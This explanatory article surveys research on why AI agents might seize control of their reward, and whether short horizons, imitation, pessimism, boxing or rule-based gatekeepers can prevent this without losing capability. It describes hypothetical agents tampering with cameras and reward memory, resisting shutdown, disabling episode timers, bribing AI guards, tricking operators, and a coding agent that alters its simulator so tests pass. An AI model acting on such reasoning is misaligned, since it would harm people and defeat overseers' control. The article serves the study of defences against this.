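# Why measures that reduce AI takeover incentives cost capability, and whether they must

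## What a takeover incentive is, and what capability means

In AI safety research, an artificial agent has a takeover incentive when it would collect more reward, or serve its goal better, by seizing control from people. An agent is a program that repeatedly chooses an action and observes the result. The concern is mainly about agents that plan far ahead. A program that only has to pick one good chess move has no use for control over people, but one that has to keep some number high for decades could use a great deal of it, because people might switch it off or change the number during that time.

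The three main proposals for removing the incentive are to shorten the agent's planning horizon, to have it imitate people, and to make it plan for the worst case it finds plausible. All three seem to make the agent less capable, and some theorems suggest that such a loss is unavoidable. Avoiding it depends largely on whether a measure can exclude takeover without also excluding useful plans that look like it, such as plans that gather resources or guard against interruption.

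### An agent, a box and a camera

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training agents using a number called the reward. The agent doesn't know at first how its actions affect the reward, learns this by acting, and picks actions that make the reward large. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter noted in an article for The Decoder that agents trained this way have beaten people at chess and Go and produced designs for fusion reactors.

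*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) defines the theory's two main objects, policies and world-models. At every step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. A world-model takes the same history plus a proposed action and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. Programmers can write the correct world-model into a chess agent, but nobody has one for the real world, so an agent that acts there has to consider many world-models and weight them by how well each one predicted what happened. An agent's "beliefs" are shorthand for those weights.

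Designers choose the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead it looks. They can have it count only the rewards of the next few steps, or they can use a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The agent then maximizes the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With this discounting, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough measure of the horizon in steps. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

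Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent with a long horizon would take control of its own reward. In their central thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the display, a character-recognition program turns the picture into a number, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box is magic so that the designers have a perfect measure of what they want, which sets aside the separate problem of measuring how good the world is.

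In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen says that instructing an agent to improve the world would not be enough, because somebody would still have to write the program that turns that instruction and the agent's observations into a choice of action. He has seen no convincing proposal for doing so, though he does not think it impossible. Until someone finds one, information about the goal has to reach the agent through some physical channel, such as a camera.

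### From a camera reading to a takeover

After the agent has run for a while, at least two world-models fit everything it has seen. The box hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that reward equals the number that reaches the camera. (Cohen calls these "distal" and "proximal", meaning far from and near to the agent's own computation.) Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability it assigned to the data. Both hypotheses assigned the same probability to every reading so far, so the ratio of their weights is still the prior ratio, and more data of the same kind cannot change it.

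An experiment can rule out the hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box. Suppose the box shows 0.7 and the agent slips a card reading 0.9 in front of the camera. The agent receives 0.9, which the box hypothesis had ruled out, so that hypothesis's weight drops to zero. No experiment can rule out the camera hypothesis in the same way, because the box can affect the reward only through the camera. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), published six years before Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument, has a notation for the gap between the number on the box and the reward. A state s has a true utility u*(s), and the agent receives r = d(u*(s)), where the function d itself depends on the state. When the camera has a clear view of the display, d returns the true utility unchanged. When a card reading 1 covers the lens, d returns 1 whatever the true utility is.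 The agent's actions change the state, so they can change d as well.

Whether the agent should run the experiment can depend on how far ahead it looks. Suppose the world stands at 0.7, the agent gives the camera hypothesis a weight of only 1%, and a test means giving up one step's reward, 0.7. If the camera hypothesis is right, controlling the signal would raise the reward from 0.7 to 1, a gain of 0.3 per step. The expected gain is 1% of that, or 0.003 per step, so it exceeds the lost reward once the horizon is longer than about 233 steps. An agent with γ = 0.99 looks roughly 100 steps ahead and should leave the card alone, while an agent with γ = 0.999 looks roughly 1,000 steps ahead and should try it. This calculation ignores any reward the agent gives up to keep control of the signal afterwards. Including it would raise the threshold, but a long enough horizon outweighs any fixed loss.

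Once the agent has learned that its reward depends on the number the camera reads, it maximizes that number. Showing the camera a card that reads 1 would work briefly, until people noticed, took the card down and switched off the computer, ending all later reward. Such petty tampering is therefore a poor plan for an agent with a long horizon. The hosts of Hear This Idea raised a less noticeable method with Cohen, in which the agent rewrites the memory cell that stores its reward, but somebody could still turn the machine off the next day. To get near-certain reward over a long future, the agent needs people to be unable to interfere, so its incentive to tamper becomes an incentive to take over.

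The agent also never reaches a point where it has enough security. In Cohen's example, an agent that can raise its chance of maximal reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ will do so, because its objective doesn't penalize the effort. Asteroids and cosmic rays, like people, threaten the camera, and more energy always provides a little more protection. In their article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would have to compete with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth and would have none left to live on.

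Other AI agents may not be reliable guards. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen argues that if the guards are also reinforcement learners, the strongest agent can offer to set their rewards to the maximum, along with its own, if they don't intervene, and people cannot offer them as much.

Parts of this argument predate 2022. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that an agent with broad enough powers could tamper with the mechanism that produces its reward, as an agent playing a board game might tamper with the sensor that counts its score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the reward function as a piece of code that an agent may have reason to alter. Researchers often call such behaviour wireheading. Engineers have also collected many cases of programs that exploited a badly chosen reward. Cohen and colleagues argued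 in 2021 that careful design would not be enough to prevent the problem, because an agent with enough power can interfere with the process that delivers the reward, so doing the task is never strictly necessary for getting the reward. The 2022 argument adds an account of how an agent would come to learn this, starting from data in which the reward signal had always matched the state of the world.

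The argument depends less on the box than it may seem. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* retells it with an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a smile, and that glues a photograph of a smiling person to the lens.

In this example, an agent certain of the box hypothesis would do good by construction, since the box tracks how good the world is. Cohen grants that such an agent might still seek power, to make sure that everything goes well. So an observer who saw an agent gathering resources and guarding its plans against interruption could not tell from that alone which hypothesis it was acting on.

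### What the argument assumes

Cohen breaks the argument into six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and gathers information when the information is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias in favour of the hypothesis its designers intended (here, the box hypothesis).
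4. Experiments that would tell the hypotheses apart are cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would let it take control from people.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The assumption about bias seems the most open to dispute, and Cohen himself says that it fails for some agents. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and sends me a number", so the program should not use even one move to test the second. But an agent whose work requires it to understand cameras, computers and the people who run them already has most of the parts of the camera hypothesis.

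Designers could try to create the bias on purpose. A host of the podcast Hear This Idea suggested holding cards in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those readings do not count. But the agent would have to receive that message through some signal, such as a button press, and the camera hypothesis can be revised to include it: "reward equals the number at the camera as long as nobody presses the button." This version is slightly more complicated and fits the new data perfectly. Cohen leaves open whether designers could add enough such complications to make an agent disregard the camera hypothesis altogether, and he would like someone to find out.

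One of the hosts questioned the assumption that takeover is possible, pointing out that large and capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen's argument concerns agents far more capable than humans, with a wide range of actions available to them, and history has no examples of such agents. The conclusion applies only to agents that satisfy the assumptions, and Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that it does not address which agents people are likely to build.

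Designers of safer agents can therefore try to break these assumptions. Myopia, a deliberately short horizon, is meant to break the assumption that an agent loses little by experimenting, because a test uses up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. Imitation removes the reward whose origin the system could form hypotheses about, which all six assumptions presuppose. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends imitation against the main arguments that advanced imitators would be dangerous too. Pessimism, judging each policy by its worst result over a set of plausible world-models, most likely breaks the assumption of rational information-gathering, since a pessimist will decline an informative experiment that might go badly. Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates that assumption, and his doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism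 for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), offers pessimism as a way to avoid the catastrophe that the assumptions lead to.

### Whether a trained agent pursues reward at all

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent pursues reward. A well-known objection, which the hosts of Hear This Idea took from a post by the researcher Alex Turner, is that reward is not the optimization target. In much of reinforcement learning, the training procedure runs the policy, records the reward, and adjusts the policy so that choices that came before high reward become more frequent. These steps don't require the finished policy to plan for reward, or to represent it at all.

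The hosts compared training to breeding dogs, rather than to the usual picture of a dog that does tricks because it wants treats. A breeder takes a litter of ten, picks the dog that does a trick best, breeds from it and repeats. The descendants will be good at the trick, but they need not know the breeder's criterion. This kind of selection favours any trait that went along with success in training. If the number on the box rose whenever more people had enough to eat, training might produce a policy that tries to get people fed and is indifferent to cameras. Evolution seems to be an example, since it selected people for reproductive fitness but few people make fitness their aim. In a talk about what reward might correspond to in natural agents, de Font Reaulx distinguishes two roles that the word "reward" conflates, a signal that drives updates and a target that the agent tries to reach.

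Cohen's main reply restates the argument without the word "reward". He considers an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To do well, it must find out in the first rounds what counts as success in each game, so it has to treat some of its observations, probably the score, as evidence about what to aim for. Those observations reach it through a physical channel that it can interfere with. The argument requires only this, whatever the observations are called. Cohen adds that an agent that collects far more reward than any person could is probably trying to.

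Part of the disagreement is about wording. Cohen says that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, where another researcher would say that it wants to win, and he regards the two descriptions as equivalent. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he explains that an agent in his sense would start out unsure whether "reward" is what its supervisor hopes for or the physical signal. He prefers his wording because it shows how strongly biased an agent would have to be never to consider that question.

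Cohen calls evolution a slow and rather dumb optimizer that is still shaping us. It can also respond only to what has already happened. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have fitted human desires to them, but a training algorithm with a decent world-model can predict the equivalent of a sperm bank and adjust the policy before one exists.

The reply is convincing for agents that must work out during a task what they should achieve, but less convincing for a policy whose goals were settled earlier in training. Such a policy could investigate the source of the score as thoroughly as Cohen requires and use what it learns only to pursue the goals it already has. It would then have no reason to tape a card over the camera as an end in itself. It might still have other reasons to keep people from interfering, because many long-term goals are easier to reach with more power, a possibility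 that the theorems on power-seeking address. How often training produces each kind of policy is an empirical question.

### Four senses of capability

When people say that a safety measure makes an agent less capable, they may mean any of four things.

In the narrowest sense, capability is reward attained, meaning how much reward the policy collects, whether or not anyone benefits. Theorems about optimal policies nearly always use this sense. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write that keeping an agent close to a trusted policy limits the upside of reinforcement learning because it forgoes optimal policies, which here are the policies that collect the most reward.

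Usefulness is how much the policy achieves of what people wanted from it. In the magic-box example, usefulness is the number on the box, which represents the true state of the world, while reward attained is the number at the camera. The two numbers agree until something comes between the box and the camera. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues warn that even a rare difference between an agent's reward and its designers' true utility can lead to very bad outcomes, because the agent may steer toward situations in which the two differ.

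Capability can also mean the range of tasks an agent can handle. A chess program may earn all the available reward and still be useful only for chess. Some safety measures narrow this range without reducing performance within it. For example, Cohen's boxed agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and is concerned only with what happens before the operator opens the door. The operator can ask it nearly anything, but it cannot trade on a market or run a factory, because it can contribute only what the operator understands and carries out of the room. Cohen conceded to the Center for AI Policy that this would be inconvenient for some applications.

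Capability can also mean knowledge of the world, or how well the agent's world-models predict. An agent can know a great deal that it never acts on. If the boxed agent were intelligent enough, it would understand how its words might affect the whole world after the door opens, but this wouldn't change its choices, since no reward within its horizon depends on those effects. An agent with a short horizon can also learn from every earlier session while caring only about the present one. Imitators, too, may have abilities that their output doesn't show. Cohen observes that predicting precisely how a person will finish an essay may take more computing skill than the person has, even though the resulting essay is no better than that person would have written. He adds that further training toward some other objective might unlock the hidden ability, so modest behaviour doesn't prove that a system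 is harmless.

"Alignment tax" is the common name for the extra money, computing power or time that a safe system needs to match an unsafe one's performance, or for the performance it loses with the same resources. The choice of performance measure can determine whether the safe system comes out behind or ahead. Suppose one agent covers its camera with a card reading 1, so that its reward is 1, and lets the actual state of the world fall to 0.2. Another leaves the camera alone and keeps the world at 0.7, so its reward is also 0.7. The second, safe agent has an alignment tax of 0.3 if performance means reward, but it is 0.5 ahead if performance means usefulness.

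## Why restricting an agent lowers its reward, and when it lowers its usefulness

Shortening an agent's horizon, having it imitate people and making it plan for the worst case are very different measures, but each leaves a smaller set of policies that the agent might follow. A smaller set can never contain a better policy, if "better" means more reward. Write Π for the set of all policies, S for those that remain after a restriction, and J(π) for the reward that policy π collects on average. Then

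max J(π) over S ≤ max J(π) over Π.

The best policy in the restricted set S also belongs to the full set Π, so the best policy in Π earns at least as much reward. The two rewards are equal only if S contains a policy that is optimal in Π.

*CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, defines S in a standard way. Every policy has an expected reward and an expected cost, which for a delivery robot might be the number of collisions. Designers set a limit on the cost, and S contains the policies that stay within it. Solving for the best policy in S also gives a multiplier for the limit, which is roughly how fast the best attainable reward would rise if the designers relaxed the limit. When the multiplier is zero, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains, the best policy stays below the limit anyway. When it is positive, the best policy goes right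 up to the limit, and the agent gives up some reward to stay within it.

People in AI safety often make the stronger, informal claim that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some other agent achieves more of it unsafely. The inequality allows ties, whereas this claim implies that they are rare. That seems plausible for open-ended goals, since an unsafe agent can do everything a safe one can, and a little more energy or protection from interruption nearly always helps. The claim fails for goals with a ceiling that a safe agent can reach, such as beating a weak opponent at chess. It also requires that the goal leave out something people care about, because otherwise an agent that harmed people would achieve less of it.

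The inequality also compares only the best policies, which training rarely finds. Ruling out many bad policies can help training find a good one, so a restricted agent may collect more reward in practice than an unrestricted one.

### Three plans

Suppose an agent has three plans to choose from. Ordinary work has a reward and a usefulness of 0.6. A novel plan that people would welcome has 0.8 for both. Seizing control of the reward has a reward of 1.0 and a usefulness of −1. The agent picks whichever permitted plan has the highest reward.

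| What the agent may do | Plan it picks | Reward | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | Seizing the reward | 1.0 | −1 |
| Anything except seizing the reward | The novel plan | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only ordinary work | Ordinary work | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Banning only the seizure lowers reward by 0.2 but doesn't lower usefulness, because the most useful plan is still available. Banning everything novel lowers reward by another 0.2 and usefulness by 0.2, but usefulness is still 0.6, compared with −1 under no ban. A restriction that removes the most useful plan therefore lowers usefulness relative to that plan, but it can still raise usefulness relative to what the agent would otherwise have done.

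The narrow ban is better only if it is reliable enough. Suppose that under this ban the seizure goes unrecognized with probability p, and the agent then carries it out. Expected usefulness is 0.8(1 − p) − p, or 0.8 − 1.8p, compared with a certain 0.6 under the crude ban. The narrow ban is therefore better if p is below about 11%. But a usefulness of −1 is probably far too mild for a takeover. If the figure were −100, p would have to be below about one in 500. So the case for a crude measure gets stronger as the worst outcome gets worse, even though the measure blocks the same useful plans.

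The choice is harder in practice than in this example, where the plans are labeled. Designers have to distinguish a novel good plan from a seizure of power by what the agent does, and both may involve gathering resources.

### When a restriction makes reward a better guide

The agent in the example goes wrong because reward and usefulness rank the plans differently. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. If one function is the agent's reward and the other is what people want, raising reward can do harm. Reward and usefulness are hackable over the three plans, because moving from the novel plan to the seizure raises reward and lowers usefulness. Once the seizure is removed, reward and usefulness rank the remaining two plans the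 same way.

In their cleaning robot example, whether a worse plan can have a higher reward depends on which policies are available. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, there are eight possible plans, and none has a higher reward than another while being worth less to the owner. If the robot can also act at random, a worse plan can have a higher reward. Cleaning only the attic, with probability one half, has an expected reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning only the kitchen has a reward of 0 and is worth 1.

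Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical. If a set of policies includes some policy and all those whose action probabilities differ from it slightly, two reward functions avoid being hackable on that set only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition. The set of policies that come close to the maximum reward does too, so discarding the poor performers doesn't help. On a finite set of policies, however, there is nearly always a second reward function that ranks the policies somewhat differently from the first without contradicting it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting the possible policies or the optimization, unless designers give up on maximizing reward.

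Their definition is strict, as they acknowledge. A single reversed pair makes two reward functions hackable, even if training would never come across that pair, so hackability is far from a guarantee that anything will go wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the theorem about finite lists and extends the analysis from rewards to world-models. It shows that an agent planning with an inaccurate world-model can prefer the worse of two policies on the large sets where hacking is unavoidable. The guarantee for finite lists has no counterpart for world-models, so an agent choosing from a short list of approved plans might still choose badly, though the harm would be limited to that of the worst plan on the list.

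Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount makes it more valuable. In their model, designers convey a limited number of bits of information about what they want, and the agent maximizes a reward function built from those bits. The baseline is a policy chosen in complete ignorance, such as a neural network with random settings, which will most likely achieve nothing and do little damage. Under their conditions, an agent that fully maximizes its imperfect reward does much worse than this baseline unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information. An agent under milder pressure to maximize stays closer to the baseline and can do better than the baseline does. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law.

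The law holds no matter how few bits the designers supply, as long as some of the best ignorant policies are actually better than others. It states that a suitable reward function and degree of pressure exist but gives no method for finding them, and the gain might be tiny. Marklund and colleagues add that limiting capability limits the value a system can produce, and they consider reducing the risk without that loss an open problem.

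### Safety measures as dials

Many measures can be applied to different degrees, and researchers sometimes compare them to a dial between "safer but less capable" and "more capable but less safe". Some argue that every project to build very capable AI will have such dials. Developers can test a system for longer before release, which takes money, computing power and staff away from building the next one. They can have people review its plans, which slows it down and rules out plans that nobody understands. They can withhold internet access, funds or extra computers. They can also have it follow laws and customs more cautiously, which will exclude some actions that would have been very good.

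Four examples don't prove that dials are inevitable, since a clever design might avoid all of them. Testing is the closest to a universal dial. Some testing makes a system more capable, because its developers learn how it works, but beyond a certain point more testing only adds safety. A project could avoid this dial if everyone involved were already certain that the system was safe, which seems unlikely, or if further tests could not detect the danger. If tests could not detect the danger, the developers would still have to decide whether to run the system at all, and that decision is a dial that sacrifices much more usefulness.

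More testing delays useful plans, while a strict rule about customs permanently rules some out. An alignment tax is infinite if an unsafe system could carry out plans that a safe one could never match, no matter how much extra time, money or computing power it had. Supporters of the dial argument propose rejecting a safety measure if it has an infinite tax and also leaves the system too limited to do safety research beyond human level. A limited system that can do this research might still help people build a better one.

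Whether a tax is infinite again depends on how performance is measured. In the three-plan example, the narrow ban imposes an infinite tax on reward but none on usefulness. The test makes sense only for plans that people would want carried out.

Among measures that pass, a lower capability tax seems better, because competing developers will be tempted to relax a measure that sacrifices a lot of capability. One objection is that the size of the tax matters less than whether outsiders can check a measure's setting, since governments and rival companies can then force everyone to use it. Both can matter, because enforcement is never perfect and people go to much more trouble to evade a tax of 80% than one of 0.1%.

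Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes when each consideration should dominate. A developer may share the beliefs of the people worried about safety but be under pressure from a rival, or its staff may be able to bargain for concessions up to some total loss of usefulness. In both cases the developer will adopt the measures that add the most safety for each unit of lost usefulness, so making measures less restrictive without making them less safe helps directly. When the pressure comes from regulators or the public, the developer has a reason to satisfy them instead, and whether it adopts a measure may depend more on whether outsiders can understand and verify it. This probably favours crude measures, because an inspector can check that an agent does nothing novel more easily than that it does nothing novel and dangerous.

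### Can a rule tell the plans apart?

An example from Marklund and colleagues shows why writing the narrow ban is hard. A coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This leaves the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Designers can prohibit this trick once they know about it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. They could forbid the agent to change any threshold or simulator, but then it couldn't correct a threshold that an engineer had set badly.

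Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a limit on what rules can achieve even when the forbidden act is clearly defined. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain operation. If a program breaks this rule, the gatekeeper can eventually find out by running it and watching. But if a machine must be able to check each certificate in a finite time, no finite rulebook can certify every program that obeys the rule without also certifying some that break it.

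For any computation, it is possible to write a program that carries it out and then opens the safe. The program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes. A complete rulebook would have to identify every computation that never finishes, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no procedure can do this. For example, a program could search the even numbers from 4 upward for one that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. Certifying that program as safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which states that no such number exists.

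The gaps in a rulebook are also easy to find. For any sound rulebook (one that never certifies an unsafe program), Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound rulebook cannot certify this program, because the program would then find the certificate and open the safe. The program therefore searches forever without opening the safe, so it is safe but uncertified. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code. If programs have a time limit, a checker can always determine whether they are safe, but for some programs a checker that is never wrong needs about as long as it would take to run them to the limit.

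A gatekeeper that never admits an unsafe program must therefore reject or delay some safe ones. This doesn't necessarily sacrifice anything useful. The programs in the proofs are contrived, and simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the problem rarely arises by accident. The gatekeeper can also work without classifying every program, as long as it has a list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. In terms of the inequality, there is no loss if the list includes one of the best plans.

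Preventing takeover is harder than these results suggest, for two reasons. An agent that wanted to get past the gatekeeper would have a reason to write the contrived programs that random sampling rarely produces. Also, opening a safe is a single operation that a machine can recognize, but nobody has described taking control from people as precisely.

A related theorem concerns answers instead of actions. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, define a system as accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and as trusted if people assume it is accurate. They prove that such a system must fail on some problems that a person can easily and provably solve. To avoid false claims, the system must forgo some correct answers, much as the cautious gatekeeper excludes some safe programs. The proof also draws on Turing's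 argument and likewise doesn't show how often the lost cases would matter.

### Advice that helps attackers and defenders alike

A restriction must sometimes also distinguish between two people who ask the same question for different reasons. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, which concerns human misuse of AI rather than AI takeover. It begins with an experiment in which the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user plan remarks that would make a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to expect such remarks from a coworker and asked what to look out for, the chatbot listed tactics with sample phrases, which a bully could use just as well.

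In their formal model, a defender and an attacker play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the rules and payoffs, but neither necessarily has the computing power to work out the best strategy. An AI with no such limit gives advice. Mattsson and colleagues prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

1. The advice is always enough for the defender to compute her best strategy, meaning the one that guarantees her the most whatever the attacker does.
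2. In at least one game, the advice is not enough for the attacker to compute his best strategy.
3. The advice is public, so both players receive it along with everything they need to interpret it.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. Since the advice is public, the attacker can use it to compute the defender's best strategy, and then derive his own from hers. He uses only the moves that do best against her strategy, and mixes them so that each move in her strategy gains her the same amount. This gives a system of linear equations, which has exactly one solution in almost every game. Finding his strategy from scratch is believed to be a harder kind of problem, so the advice can help him.

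Any two of the conditions can be met together, as long as the attacker could not have succeeded alone. The AI can advise the defender privately, publish its advice for both sides, or say nothing.

The conflict is less severe in another model, where the players lack information instead of computing power. Suppose the world is in one of four equally likely states. In states A and B the defender's choice alone decides who wins, and in C and D the attacker's choice does. Only the AI knows the state. If it says nothing, each side wins half the time. If it always announces the state, the defender wins in A and B and the attacker wins in C and D, so each still wins half the time. But if it announces the state only in A and B, and sends the same message in C and D so the attacker can't tell them apart, the defender always wins in A and B and wins half the time in C and D. Her chance of winning rises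 from 1/2 to 3/4, even though the attacker hears the same messages she does.

This works even if the AI doesn't know who is listening, because some of its information is valuable only to the defender. Mattsson and colleagues also describe a game without such information, in which both players search for a treasure in one of two places. Telling only the defender where it is would raise her expected share from 1/2 to 3/4, but telling both leaves each with 1/2.

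When the available information doesn't distinguish honest users from attackers, developers can try vetting users or having the AI ask questions that a real victim could answer more easily than a bully. An attacker may respond by inventing answers, or by behaving well for several conversations until he wants advice valuable enough to justify the effort. Developers could also make the advice less precise for everyone, but that would make it less useful to honest users.

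## Short planning horizons

Seizing control from people would take time. Designers who cannot write a rule that recognizes a takeover may still be able to prevent one by giving the agent a planning horizon that ends before it would benefit from a takeover. The agent would then have no reason to start a takeover, even if it knew how to succeed. But the horizon excludes plans based only on when their rewards arrive, so it also excludes useful plans whose rewards take as long to arrive.

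### Choosing a discount factor

Suppose an agent has three options. Ordinary work earns a reward of 0.6 at every step. An honest project earns nothing for 900 steps and then 0.9 per step forever. A takeover earns nothing for 1,000 steps and then 1 per step forever. With a discount factor γ, a reward of 1 per step that starts after n steps has a discounted value of γⁿ/(1 − γ). Dropping the shared factor 1/(1 − γ) leaves 0.6 for ordinary work, 0.9γ⁹⁰⁰ for the project and γ¹⁰⁰⁰ for the takeover.

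The agent prefers the takeover to ordinary work once its discount factor γ exceeds about 0.99949. It prefers the project to ordinary work only once γ exceeds about 0.99955, and by then it prefers the takeover to both. No discount factor makes the agent choose the project, so the designers can only set γ to get ordinary work or a takeover.

If the takeover needs 5,000 steps, the agent chooses the project for any γ between about 0.99955 and 0.99997. The table shows the value of each option at four discount factors.

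| γ | Ordinary work | Project | Takeover after 1,000 steps | Takeover after 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 0.9995 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 0.9999 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.99999 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

At γ = 0.9999, the agent chooses the project if a takeover needs 5,000 steps but chooses the takeover if it needs only 1,000. So designers who want the agent to choose the project have to know roughly how long a takeover would take, and a more capable agent may need less time than they expect. With these rewards, there is a value of γ at which the agent chooses the project only if the takeover needs more than about 1,134 steps, a quarter longer than the project's own delay.

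Designers will be tempted to give AI systems longer planning horizons as the systems become able to complete longer tasks, but a longer horizon can also give a system more reason to resist shutdown.

### Long memory, short horizon

Instead of discounting, designers can use a cutoff. They divide the agent's life into episodes, counting rewards within an episode fully and later rewards not at all. The results in the example are much the same. If the takeover needs 1,000 steps, no cutoff makes the agent choose the project. If it needs 5,000, any cutoff between 2,700 and 41,900 steps does. A cutoff at 1,000 steps would make even the faster takeover worthless, but the project would then earn only 90 in total, compared with 600 for ordinary work.

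An agent with a short planning horizon can still have a long memory, because it uses its data and its horizon in separate calculations. First it fits a world-model to everything it has observed. Then it uses that model to predict the rewards of each possible plan, and adds up only those that arrive before the episode ends. In its thousandth one-hour episode, it can use data from the previous 999 hours to plan for the current hour. Cohen pointed out on Hear This Idea that such an agent doesn't have to start each episode by working out again where it is and whom it is talking to.

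Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent concerned only with the next hour would take over the world, but is nervous about extending the horizon much further. He also warns that how long a takeover would take may be the wrong thing to estimate. If a timer ends the episode, the agent can keep collecting rewards by stopping the timer. That probably takes much less time than taking over the world. Once the timer has stopped, the agent effectively has a long horizon, and a slow takeover may be worth starting. Designers who rely on a timer should therefore ask how long the agent would need to disable it.

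### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a short horizon with physical isolation. Its boxed agent, introduced earlier, shares a sealed room with its operator. At each step the agent prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step. Each episode also has a time limit.

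The agent receives its last reward for the episode before the operator can act on its words outside. Older boxing proposals sealed in only the computer and let the AI talk to somebody outside, so it could influence the world and had time to benefit from doing so.

Cohen and colleagues prove one theorem about the agent's performance and another about its safety. In the performance theorem, a second person, the mentor, sometimes chooses the agent's actions for a whole episode. The more the agent expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because the agent starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the mentor's episodes become rarer over time. In the long run, the agent's expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's would be. Cohen and colleagues expect it to be far higher, because no person learns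 everything that their observations could teach them. An operator who supplied enough data about cancer might receive groundbreaking research proposals even if the mentor knew little about the disease, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The room alone does not ensure safety, because the agent must also believe that outside events cannot affect its rewards. Cohen and colleagues describe a world-model, similar to the camera hypothesis, in which the reward is whatever number a certain memory cell in the computer holds, including any number somebody writes there later. An agent acting on this model might trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that puts a 1 in that cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits past data exactly as well as the intended one.

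The proposed remedy is a prior that penalizes memory. A world-model that needs ℓ memory cells to predict what happens during an episode has prior weight proportional to βˡ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, every extra cell halves the weight. A model that tracks how the outside world changes during the episode, and how those changes affect the reward, should need more memory than one that predicts only events in the room. The intended model can put off modeling outside events until the episode is over, when memory is not penalized.

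If every accurate but dangerous model needs more memory than the true one, the agent probably ends up planning only with harmless models, and the probability approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, so it doesn't cover the early episodes. The memory assumption is also unproved. Cohen and colleagues found that the better-scoring agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, which is at best indirect support. The algorithm must also consider an enormous set of world-models, each of which may simulate the whole world, so nobody could run it.

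The boxed agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell whether they are. Cohen and colleagues think people could manage this by trial and error, for instance by asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its last proposal. People might still do real damage by acting on a bad answer, but the agent would have had no incentive to cause that damage.

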